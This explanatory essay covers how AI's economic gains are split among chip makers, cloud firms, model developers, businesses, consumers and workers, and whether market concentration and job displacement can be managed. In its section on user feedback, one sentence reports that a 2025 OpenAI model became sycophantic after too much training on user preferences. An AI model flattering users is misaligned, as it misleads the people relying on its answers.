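# Who captures the economic value of AI, and whether the transition to automation can be managed

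## How the value created by AI is divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions, work that companies used to pay people to do. When a machine does a job for less money than a person, the difference could go to the company that developed the AI, the business that uses it, that business's customers, or the maker of the chips it runs on. The person who used to do the job may well end up with less. In *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript from the AI policy research organization GovAI, the economist Anton Korinek called it a fundamental principle of economics that technology determines how much we can produce while institutions determine who gets it.

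Two claims recur in the debate over who benefits from AI. One is that a small number of companies and their owners may capture much of the value AI creates, which would make incomes more unequal and harm democratic government. The other is that policy can manage the disruption that widespread automation causes. Either problem can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because the same companies are involved in both.

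Monopoly profits from AI and job losses from AI can occur separately, and they need different remedies. Suppose AI doubles what every programmer gets done and all of them keep their jobs, but only one company sells AI good enough for the work. If it raises its price until it captures nearly all the value of the extra output, a few shareholders become very rich, and retraining workers would not weaken the monopoly. Now suppose that dozens of firms sell equally good AI translation for little more than the cost of running the computers. Customers get translations almost free and no AI company makes much money, but translators still lose their living, and breaking up AI companies would not help them.

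So far, large AI profits in the United States have come without mass unemployment. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, roughly double its profit of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that US unemployment was low in June 2026, at 4.3%. A national rate can hide losses in particular occupations, so some people may still have lost jobs to AI.

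### How the concern arose

Sam Altman (2021), the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described an early version of the worry in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", twenty months before his company released ChatGPT. He predicted that software able to think and learn would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero, that power would shift from labor to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of land, paid in cash, with the proceeds distributed to every adult. On his assumptions, that came to about $13,500 per adult after ten years. At the GovAI seminar early in 2022, he summarized the idea as "make everybody an owner", and added that his economic predictions were probably bad and that listeners should take only his technological ones seriously.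 William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution, liked the aim but worried about how to administer the tax and how much avoidance it would cause. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported Altman saying that he could imagine artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at any cognitive task, breaking capitalism.

AI's impact on work was barely on Washington's policy agenda until 2026, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a forecast Fortune (2026) has tracked. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends to citizens), and in May Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat,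 called for new taxes on wealth and data centers, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. In June Anthropic (2026) wrote that the central challenge was to share the gains from AI, rather than to stimulate growth. President Donald Trump, a Republican, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, both expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). The companies and their founders have their own reasons for joining in. Axios described AI billionaires as anxious to defuse a populist revolt, and quoted Amodei's warning to the very rich that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

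### The AI supply chain

Several industries contribute to every AI service. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract is using an application. The application relies on a model, a program that its developer trained on enormous amounts of text. The model runs on specialized chips in a data center, often one that a cloud company rents out. These four layers (chips, data centers and cloud, models, and applications) make up the AI supply chain. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count training data and the tools for handling it as a fifth layer.

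A lawyer who uses an AI application pays the company that sells it, which pays the model developer, which pays the cloud company, which pays for chips. Each company tries to keep some of the money, and how well it succeeds varies a great deal by layer. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's gross margin in its October quarter was 74.8%, so about 75 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the direct cost of the goods. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of the world cloud computing market, according to figures in Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog.

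The market for AI models was fiercely competitive when Korinek and Vipra surveyed it in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). The leading developers were overtaking one another every few months, and many observers thought that their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was giving away its Llama models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The survey dates from September 2024 and its details are out of date, but it still gives a reason to distrust statements about "the AI industry" as a whole, because one layer can be fiercely competitive while the layer directly beneath it is close to a monopoly.

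Frost and colleagues found that the big listed US firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. A firm that works in several layers can afford to earn little on its model if the model brings customers to its cloud. Among the 20 largest AI firms at the end of 2025, the top seven, all listed US companies, were worth more than twice as much as the other 13 combined. Those valuations cover whole companies, including Apple's phone business and Tesla's car business, so they don't measure the value of AI alone.

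Parties that don't sell AI also gain or lose from it. Businesses such as the lawyer's firm may cut their costs, and their clients may pay less. Workers may earn more because AI makes them more productive, or lose their jobs to it. Governments tax both profits and wages, so they have an interest in which of the two grows.

### Surplus, rent and the labor share

Value capture is the part of the value a technology creates that a given party keeps, as profit, pay or lower prices. Buyers can capture value as well as sellers. A customer who would have paid $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 is $30 a month better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. When a developer gives a model away, it earns no revenue from the model and the consumer surplus is as large as it can be, which is how Korinek and Vipra describe the economics of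 Llama.

The key distinction on the seller's side is between a normal return and economic rent. A normal return is the risk-adjusted return that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, and economic rent is anything above it. If investors can get 10% a year on projects of similar risk, a company that invests 1,000 and earns 100 a year has made a normal return. One that earns 250 has also made 150 of economic rent. Rent can come from owning something scarce, such as a data center site with a connection to a crowded electricity grid, or from market power, which is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost without losing its customers to rivals.

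Rent is hard to distinguish from a return on investment in AI because companies spend so much before their first sale. A developer that has spent billions on training a model must charge more than the cost of running it just to recover that money. Large firms also have an advantage because they can spread the spending over more customers. Nvidia's gross margin, likewise, doesn't subtract the cost of designing its next chip. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of rent without an account of the investment behind it.

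The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital, who include shareholders, landlords and anyone else who owns a productive asset. In the United States, workers receive about 60 cents of each dollar the economy produces, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of economic scenarios from September 2026.

### A worked example

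An employer pays a worker 100 to do a task and charges its customers 100 for the result. AI can now do the task equally well at a computing cost of 5, and let that 5 cover everything the AI supplier needs, including a normal return. The employer switches to AI. The displaced worker finds another job, which pays 70. (All the numbers are invented.)

The net gain is 65, because the task costs 95 less than before and the worker earns 30 less. Counting what the economy produces gives the same answer if the new wage matches the worth of the new work. The task still gets done, computing uses up 5, and the worker now produces something else worth 70, so the gain is 70 − 5 = 65. The price charged for the AI doesn't change this total, but it does affect how the gain is divided, as does whether competition forces the employer to pass its saving on to customers.

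| Change in income or savings | AI sold at cost, employer passes the saving on | AI sold at cost, employer keeps the saving | AI supplier charges 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +95 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer | 0 | +95 | +10 |
| AI supplier | 0 | 0 | +85 |
| Worker | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| **Total** | **+65** | **+65** | **+65** |

Where competition is strong at every stage, customers pay 5 for what used to cost them 100, and the whole saving turns into consumer surplus. If customers have nowhere else to go, the employer can leave its price at 100 and keep the 95, even though AI itself is as cheap as it could be. That employer might be an insurer or a chain of hospitals. The AI companies earn no rent at all in this case, so someone who looked for concentrated gains only in their accounts would find nothing. And if a single supplier has the only AI worth using, it can charge 90. The employer still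 switches, because it saves 10, and the supplier collects 85 in rent. (The table lets the employer keep the 10. Rival employers might force it to pass that on to customers.)

The labor share can't be used to tell an employer's market power from an AI supplier's, because total profits rise by 95 and the worker's pay falls by 30 in both cases. Tax receipts might distinguish them, because the profits go to different companies, possibly in different countries. If the supplier that charges 90 is abroad, the employer gains 10 and the worker loses 30, so their country loses 20. The supplier's country gains 85, and the world as a whole still gains 65.

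The worker's loss also doesn't depend on who wins. She loses 30 whether AI is cheap or expensive. The winners gain 95 in every column, so they could compensate her for the 30 and keep 65, but nothing in the market obliges them to. The total gain does depend on whether she finds another job. If she never does, the economy gets the same task done as before but spends 5 on computing, a net loss of 5 (leaving aside whatever her free time is worth to her). An employer that keeps the saving would still switch, because it would still be 95 better off. Policy that gets her into the job at 70 therefore adds 70 to the total, whoever captures the rest.

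The table also simplifies by treating the whole supply chain as a single "supplier". Suppose the model developer charges 90 but depends on one chip company, which raises its prices until the computing for each task costs 80 instead of 5. The developer then keeps 10 and the chip company gains 75. The developer looks like a struggling firm in a tough market, even though customers pay the same price as before. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described thin margins on models and a dominant seller of chips, which is at least consistent with value moving from model developers to chip companies in this way.

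Real productivity studies usually measure something like the bottom row of the table and not the other rows. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, discusses research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant. Their company could use such a gain to raise pay, shorten hours, serve more customers with the same staff, or cut staff and keep the savings. According to Marciniak, the outcome depends on whether AI complements or replaces the tasks, who owns the system and its data, how much competition the company faces, and how much bargaining power its workers have.

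Anthropic's scenarios repeat the exercise for the whole US economy in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI has about the impact the internet had, output is $34.1 trillion and the labor share is 59.4%. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, output is $44.4 trillion and the labor share is 45.2%. These figures imply that workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in both scenarios, so the additional $10.3 trillion of output in the extreme one goes entirely to owners of capital. Anthropic sells AI and is a party to this debate. Its model leaves out any policy response, and some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The capital share also covers the owners of every business, building and machine in the country, so the figures don't show whether the gains would go to the shareholders of a few AI companies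 or to a much wider set of owners.

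## Why a few firms may dominate AI supply, and why they may not

In the example above, one AI supplier could charge 90 for a task that cost it 5 because nobody else sold AI good enough for the work. Scholars disagree about how common that situation will be. Korinek and Vipra describe several forces that could leave only a few firms, or even one, supplying frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that these forces are weak and getting weaker. Their essay covers models but not chips or cloud computing, which is an important omission.

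### The cost of training

A developer pays to train a model before having any customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the finished model to a particular job costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little, so the developer with the most requests has the lowest average cost. If a hypothetical model cost $1 billion to train and 1 cent per request to run, its average cost would be 11 cents per request over 10 billion requests and 2 cents over 100 billion.

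| Requests served | Training cost per request | Running cost per request | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 cent | 11 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 1.1 cents |

The small developer can't match the large one's price without losing money. This looks like a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, though a second developer may survive if training costs are low enough. If two developers split the trillion requests, each with its own $1 billion model, their average cost is 1.2 cents per request instead of 1.1, and customers might pay the extra tenth of a cent to have a choice. If training cost $100 billion, a single developer would average 11 cents per request and each of the two would average 21, and it's hard to see both surviving.

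The important measure is the cost of training relative to the size of the market, and Goldstein and Salib think this is modest. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, compared with perhaps $5 billion to answer ChatGPT users' requests and more than $13 billion of revenue at OpenAI in 2025.

That comparison understates a developer's fixed costs, because it counts only one training run. The developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the next model, and if it stops it will fall behind within months. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading developers' significant losses mainly to spending on research and growth. If a company has to keep up that spending just to keep its customers, the spending is a fixed cost. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled every year. If the market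 stayed the same size, that would leave room for fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing fast too. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite. Korinek and Vipra didn't claim to know whether spending or the market would grow faster, and nobody else seems to know either.

Large developers also benefit from economies of scope. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a contract, so its developer spreads the cost of training over many industries, while a firm that trained a model from scratch for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers. Goldstein and Salib answer that no single model can serve everyone because tastes differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner, some prefer ChatGPT's, and a few pay for both.

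The evidence on tastes is mixed at best. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of American users, who used 2.6 AI tools on average. The value they placed on AI didn't depend significantly on which tools they used, so the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, customers can protect themselves from a price rise by switching suppliers, but the argument that variety will keep many suppliers in business is weaker.

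### Fast followers

The more serious threat to a dominant developer comes from firms that arrive later and spend less. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a much better one, V3, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research behind the model, but they reply that other firms can now use DeepSeek's published methods without repeating that work. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model two years later would cost about $125 million. Because performance improves only slowly as computing increases, a firm can also spend far less than the leader and end up only slightly behind.

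For more than two years, open-weight models have trailed proprietary ones without catching up or falling far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind on the day its weights were released, compared with 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

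Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions aren't available to developers. If that difference still holds, public scores understate how far behind the followers are.

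A lead of a few months can be worth a lot. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up and many people keep paying for the best. Prices in October 2026 fit this account. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Kimi's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much and scored 58 on a widely used index, against Kimi's 55. Its buyers were paying double for three more points, or for something the index doesn't measure. The prices alone don't show how much of the difference was profit, since the two models may cost different amounts to run.

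Followers may also depend on the leaders. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. If the followers can't manage without distillation, the leaders could lengthen their lead by blocking it. The Chinese technology commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after the American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, and repeats Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its own design work. This is modest evidence, because it concerns one model released only a couple of months into the crackdown, and Moonshot isn't a neutral source.

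A shortage of computing power is easier to document. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights avoids part of the problem because other companies can then run the model themselves, though they still need chips to do so.

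### Chips, data and researchers

In early 2024, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data center GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. Several of the companies that make the chips, or the equipment for making them, were also close to monopolists. Profits on this scale have attracted competitors. Google designs its own AI chips, Amazon and Microsoft have worked on theirs, and Goldstein and Salib also name AMD and Intel. But new capacity takes years to build. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A rival that wants parts from the same suppliers may have to wait behind those orders.

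Korinek and Vipra warned that good public text was running out and that 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Companies such as Google and Meta, which own huge stores of text and video, stood to gain. Developers have found ways around the shortage. They can train on data that models generate, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. Goldstein and Salib think that the engineers who build good practice problems now matter more than large amounts of text. Both methods need a lot of computing, though, so they ease the shortage of data but make chips more important.

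Researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to lure them away from the leaders, but newcomers have managed it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models in the world. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. For models, at least, the main barrier to entry seems to be the amount of money needed.

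### Feedback from users and from AI itself

Social media companies became dominant partly because each new user made the service more valuable to everyone else on it. But a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when somebody else signs up. Users do supply data, which could improve the model and attract more users. Goldstein and Salib consider this loop weak, because reinforcement learning barely uses customers' conversations. They add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as happened in 2025 when one of OpenAI's models became sycophantic. Korinek and Vipra mostly agree, writing in 2024 that user data wasn't the main source of improvement. They worry more about habit, which keeps people with a familiar product after a better one appears.

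They also describe a loop that doesn't depend on users. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, so a small lead may grow into a large one. If this were already happening among the models on sale, the followers should be falling further behind, but Raschka's figures show no such trend. However, Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be pulling ahead, and public benchmarks, however good, wouldn't show it. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence against concentration.

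### Companies that own several layers

Vertical integration, where one company works at several stages of the supply chain, can benefit customers. If a chip company, a cloud company and a model developer each add a markup, the customer pays all three, but a combined firm has reason to add only one. The danger is that a combined firm can refuse its rivals chips, data or access to customers. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models.

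OpenAI has since found other backers. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round from February 2026 that included Amazon and Nvidia. This makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but it also gives Nvidia, the dominant chip company, a stake in a very large buyer of computing. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Hugging Face is the website where many developers publish open-weight models, so the purchase would also give Nvidia a role in distributing models.

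Vertical integration sometimes adds a competitor. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly when it moved into chips. They leave vertical integration out of their main argument because they find its effects hard to predict. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, treats vertical integration as one of the main risks and warns that it can weaken competition even while model prices are falling. One of its examples is Anthropic's release of its Mythos models to selected companies only. Anthropic restricted the release for a cybersecurity reason, but the selected companies could still gain an advantage over others.

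### The layers in late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its October quarter, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Its net profit works out at 56 cents of each dollar of sales. Unlike gross margin, net profit is measured after current research spending, overheads and tax, so Nvidia earns this much even after paying to design its next chips. The company expects its gross margin to fall only slightly in the following quarter, from 74.8% to 71–72%. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023, below its 98% share of data center GPUs.

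A few firms have also dominated the cloud layer. The OECD puts the three largest providers at 74% of the world market in 2023, slightly above the two thirds quoted earlier. It also reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few newcomers can raise that much. However, according to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's sales to a group of customers that includes specialized AI cloud companies nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. Those sales grew faster than its data center business as a whole. Some of the new computing capacity is therefore going to firms outside the top three.

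The market for language models looks competitive. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers counted by the OECD rose from 9 to 47, and its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, and a place in that group typically lasted only a few months. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes an estimate that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year while its revenue grew only moderately, because the price of any given capability fell almost as fast as output rose.

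A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. AI agents, which carry out long jobs by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% but a job takes ten times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much.

Reliable market shares for models and applications are hard to find. In applications, the OECD worries about default settings and bundling, which matter because Google and Microsoft can add AI to office software that people already use.

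Korinek and Vipra expected cheap models and loss-making developers at this stage, so neither settles whether a few firms will dominate. Many digital platforms competed at a loss for years until most gave up, and the survivors then charged monopoly prices. Entry and exit are therefore a better guide than prices. There was a burst of exits in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of the AI start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. The OECD's counts have risen since then, so for now the evidence on models favours Goldstein and Salib. If those counts began to fall while training budgets kept rising, a shake-out would look much more likely.

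Goldstein and Salib even welcome a little market power. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation. In Aghion and Howitt's model, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need better products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think a six-month lead in AI works like a patent. The leader earns high profits until followers take them away, and then it has to innovate again. This argument depends on the lead being short, so it applies much less well to chips, where Nvidia has been dominant since at least 2023.

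### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of his working paper. He was studying whether better technology had mostly raised profits or lowered prices. His estimate counts only what innovators earned above a normal return.

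Nordhaus's estimate rests on two figures for American business outside farming. Innovators kept about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that share then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and rivals imitated or improved on the original. Together, these figures imply that innovators keep roughly 2% overall. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and about $4.50 in the third. At a discount rate of 10%, chosen for illustration, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. The inventor's earnings are then worth about $26 today and the total benefit to society about $1,100, so the inventor keeps 2.3%. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to individual major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a minuscule fraction.

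He used the result to explain the dot-com bubble. Share prices in computing, software and telecommunications rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if companies could keep 90% of the benefit from their innovations. By his estimates, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

The share for AI could be above or below his average, which covers both weather forecasts, whose benefits nobody can keep to themselves, and patented drugs, whose makers may keep a large part. Competitors match a new AI model within months, so a developer's advantage erodes much faster than 20% a year, and developers might keep even less than 2%. Nvidia's advantage seems to be eroding far more slowly. If AI speeds up its own development, as Korinek and Vipra fear, the leader's share might not erode at all.

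Nvidia's profits are already hard to reconcile with the historical figure. At its October-quarter rate, the company earns about $261 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of AI's value to society, AI would be worth almost $12 trillion a year, about a third of US output in Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030. The comparison is rough, because part of the profit is a normal return and Nvidia's customers are buying chips now for benefits they hope to collect over many years. But the gap is so large that either Nvidia is keeping much more than innovators usually do, or its customers expect more from AI than they are getting so far.

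AI companies could earn large profits even if competition keeps their margins low. Goldstein and Salib describe a 2045 scenario in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year and a profit margin of only 1% because of competition. Each would earn $100 billion a year, in a world economy of $672 trillion. They call the scenario plausible but don't present it as a forecast, and they concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus instead.

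### What users gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure consumer surplus directly. They asked American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they calculated that the average user would need $124.50 to do so. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year as of March 2026. *What is generative AI worth?*, the latest update, by Nguyen, gives $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the recent growth came from new users.

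Users varied widely around the average of $124.50. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. Since the calculation caps everyone at $500, that 12% accounts for roughly $60 of the average. The true total could be higher because of the cap. It could also be lower, because people who turn down money in a survey might accept a real offer, and because people usually want more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

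Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion of consumer revenue from generative AI worldwide in 2025, and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. That is probably right for people who use a chatbot at home for little or nothing, but the comparison is a poor guide to AI as a whole. The revenue figure excludes sales to businesses, and OpenAI's annualized revenue from all its customers was already well above that by March 2026. The survey also doesn't cover what businesses gain from AI or whether they pass their savings on to customers.

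## What a dominant AI supplier can charge, and what competition policy can do

Even a company with no rivals can't charge whatever it likes, because customers buy less as the price rises. The Lerner rule, named after the economist Abba Lerner, gives the price at which such a company earns the most:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If e is 2, half the price is markup, so the company charges twice its marginal cost.

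Suppose that an AI supplier has a marginal cost of 5 per task and sells 100 tasks at a price of 10, for a profit of 500. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, lowering the price to 8 would increase sales to about 156 tasks but reduce profit to 469. Raising the price to 12 would reduce sales to about 69 tasks and profit to 486. The most profitable price is therefore 10, or twice marginal cost. It would be only 25% above marginal cost if the elasticity were 5, and 11 times marginal cost if the elasticity were 1.1.

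In the earlier example, every employer had the same alternative, a worker who cost 100, so all of them would buy at 99 and none at 101. Real employers have different alternatives, so a supplier loses some of them each time it raises its price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models. It uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. A monopolist that faced such demand permanently could charge many times its cost. But a business that has built its software around one model needs time to switch, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

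### A supplier that wants more than profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their investors. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out how a monopolist with such aims should set its price. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They replace the 1 in the Lerner rule with a number, M, that depends on what the company cares about:

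(P − MC) / P = M / e

A company that wants only profit has an M of 1, and one that sells at cost has an M of 0. Caring about total welfare lowers M, because a price above cost turns away customers who would gain more from AI than it costs to supply. Caring about inequality raises M if the AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if the AI competes with well-paid ones. Caring about keeping workers' pay stable always raises M, sometimes above 1, in which case the company charges more than an ordinary monopolist. With an elasticity of 2, an M of 0.5 gives a price one third above cost, and an M of 1.2 gives a price of 2.5 times cost.

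Lehr and Restrepo applied their formula to 525 US occupations. They assumed that AI could do each job for half of what the worker costs, and that 4% of workers would leave the affected occupations each year. The table shows the resulting markups as a percentage of cost.

| Who sets the price, and with what aims | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Company: profit only | 32% | 50% |
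| Company: profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Company: profit, welfare, equality and stable pay | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |
| Government: welfare, equality and stable pay | 7% for low-paid jobs, under 1% for high-paid jobs | 0% |

The profit-seeking company's markup rises over time because it competes with workers, who gradually leave. Concern for inequality barely changes any of the prices. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the country, but on average they come from households at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce. Lehr and Restrepo chose the weights on the social aims, which are generous by most companies' standards. Their company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for everyone else.

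Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a well-intentioned monopolist should mostly refrain from using its market power, except perhaps in the first few years. They also argue against raising the price further with a tax on AI, since a monopolist's high price already slows the displacement of workers, at customers' expense. This argument is much weaker if AI suppliers compete. Prices are then already close to cost, so customers have little to gain from further price cuts, and their formula gives most weight to protecting workers. The market for language models in late 2026 looks closer to the competitive case.

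### Countries that import AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys all its AI from one foreign supplier. The country has two sectors, and neither exports. One, which we can think of as local services, employs skilled and unskilled workers. The other has many firms that make slightly different products and can use AI. The supplier charges each firm an access fee for using AI at all and a usage fee for each unit it produces.

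A firm that adopts AI still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones. The displaced workers all find jobs in local services, which pushes down their wage. The AI-using firms set their prices at a fixed markup over their unit cost, and new firms enter until profits just cover fixed costs. The access fee adds to those fixed costs, so fewer firms survive and customers have less choice, and the money from both fees goes abroad.

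The supplier can't raise its fees without limit, because a firm could go back to employing people. Going back is also cheaper than it used to be, since wages have fallen. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier:

highest usage fee = c × (F / (F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here c is the cost of making one unit with workers at the new, lower wages, and s is the cost of the skilled labor that a firm still needs with AI. A is the access fee, F is the firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms. If c = 60, s = 10, F = 64 and σ = 3, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to 50 with no access fee, but only up to 38 with an access fee of 36.

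They also derive a formula that compares the country's welfare with what it would have been without AI:

welfare ratio = (m₀/m)^α × (F / (F + A))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

The first term is the gain from lower unit costs, which fall from m₀ to m. The second is the loss of variety when the access fee drives firms out. The third is the change in national income from Y₀ to Y, and α is the share of spending that goes to the sector with AI. Suppose that this share is one half, that a unit cost 64 before AI, and that income falls by 5% in every case. (All of these numbers are invented, and in the full model the fees would also affect wages and income.)

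| | AI sold at cost | Monopolist, usage fee only | Monopolist, both fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Access fee | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Unit cost with AI | 30 | 60 | 48 |
| Number of firms, for a given national income | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Change in the country's welfare | +37% | −3% | −3% |

The country gains a lot if AI is cheap and loses a little if it is expensive. The two monopoly columns match because, at every point on the frontier, the supplier takes all the savings from using AI, and customers are as well off as if firms had made everything with human workers at the new, lower wages.

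Capping only one fee is therefore useless here, so the government has to control both. If it bans the access fee in the last column, the supplier raises its usage fee from 38 to 50. If it caps the usage fee at 38 in the middle column, the supplier adds an access fee of 36.

In most models of automation, people who lose work to a machine benefit if the machine becomes more expensive, because employers give some of the work back to them. Athey and Scott Morton describe "double harm", in which a higher price leaves these workers worse off. Suppose a worker's pay falls from 100 to 70 when cheap AI arrives, while prices fall by 10%. Her pay now buys what 78 would have bought before. The supplier then raises its fees, but AI is still slightly cheaper than she is, so her old employer doesn't rehire her. Prices climb to 2% below their original level, and her pay of 70 now buys only what 71 would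 have bought before AI arrived.

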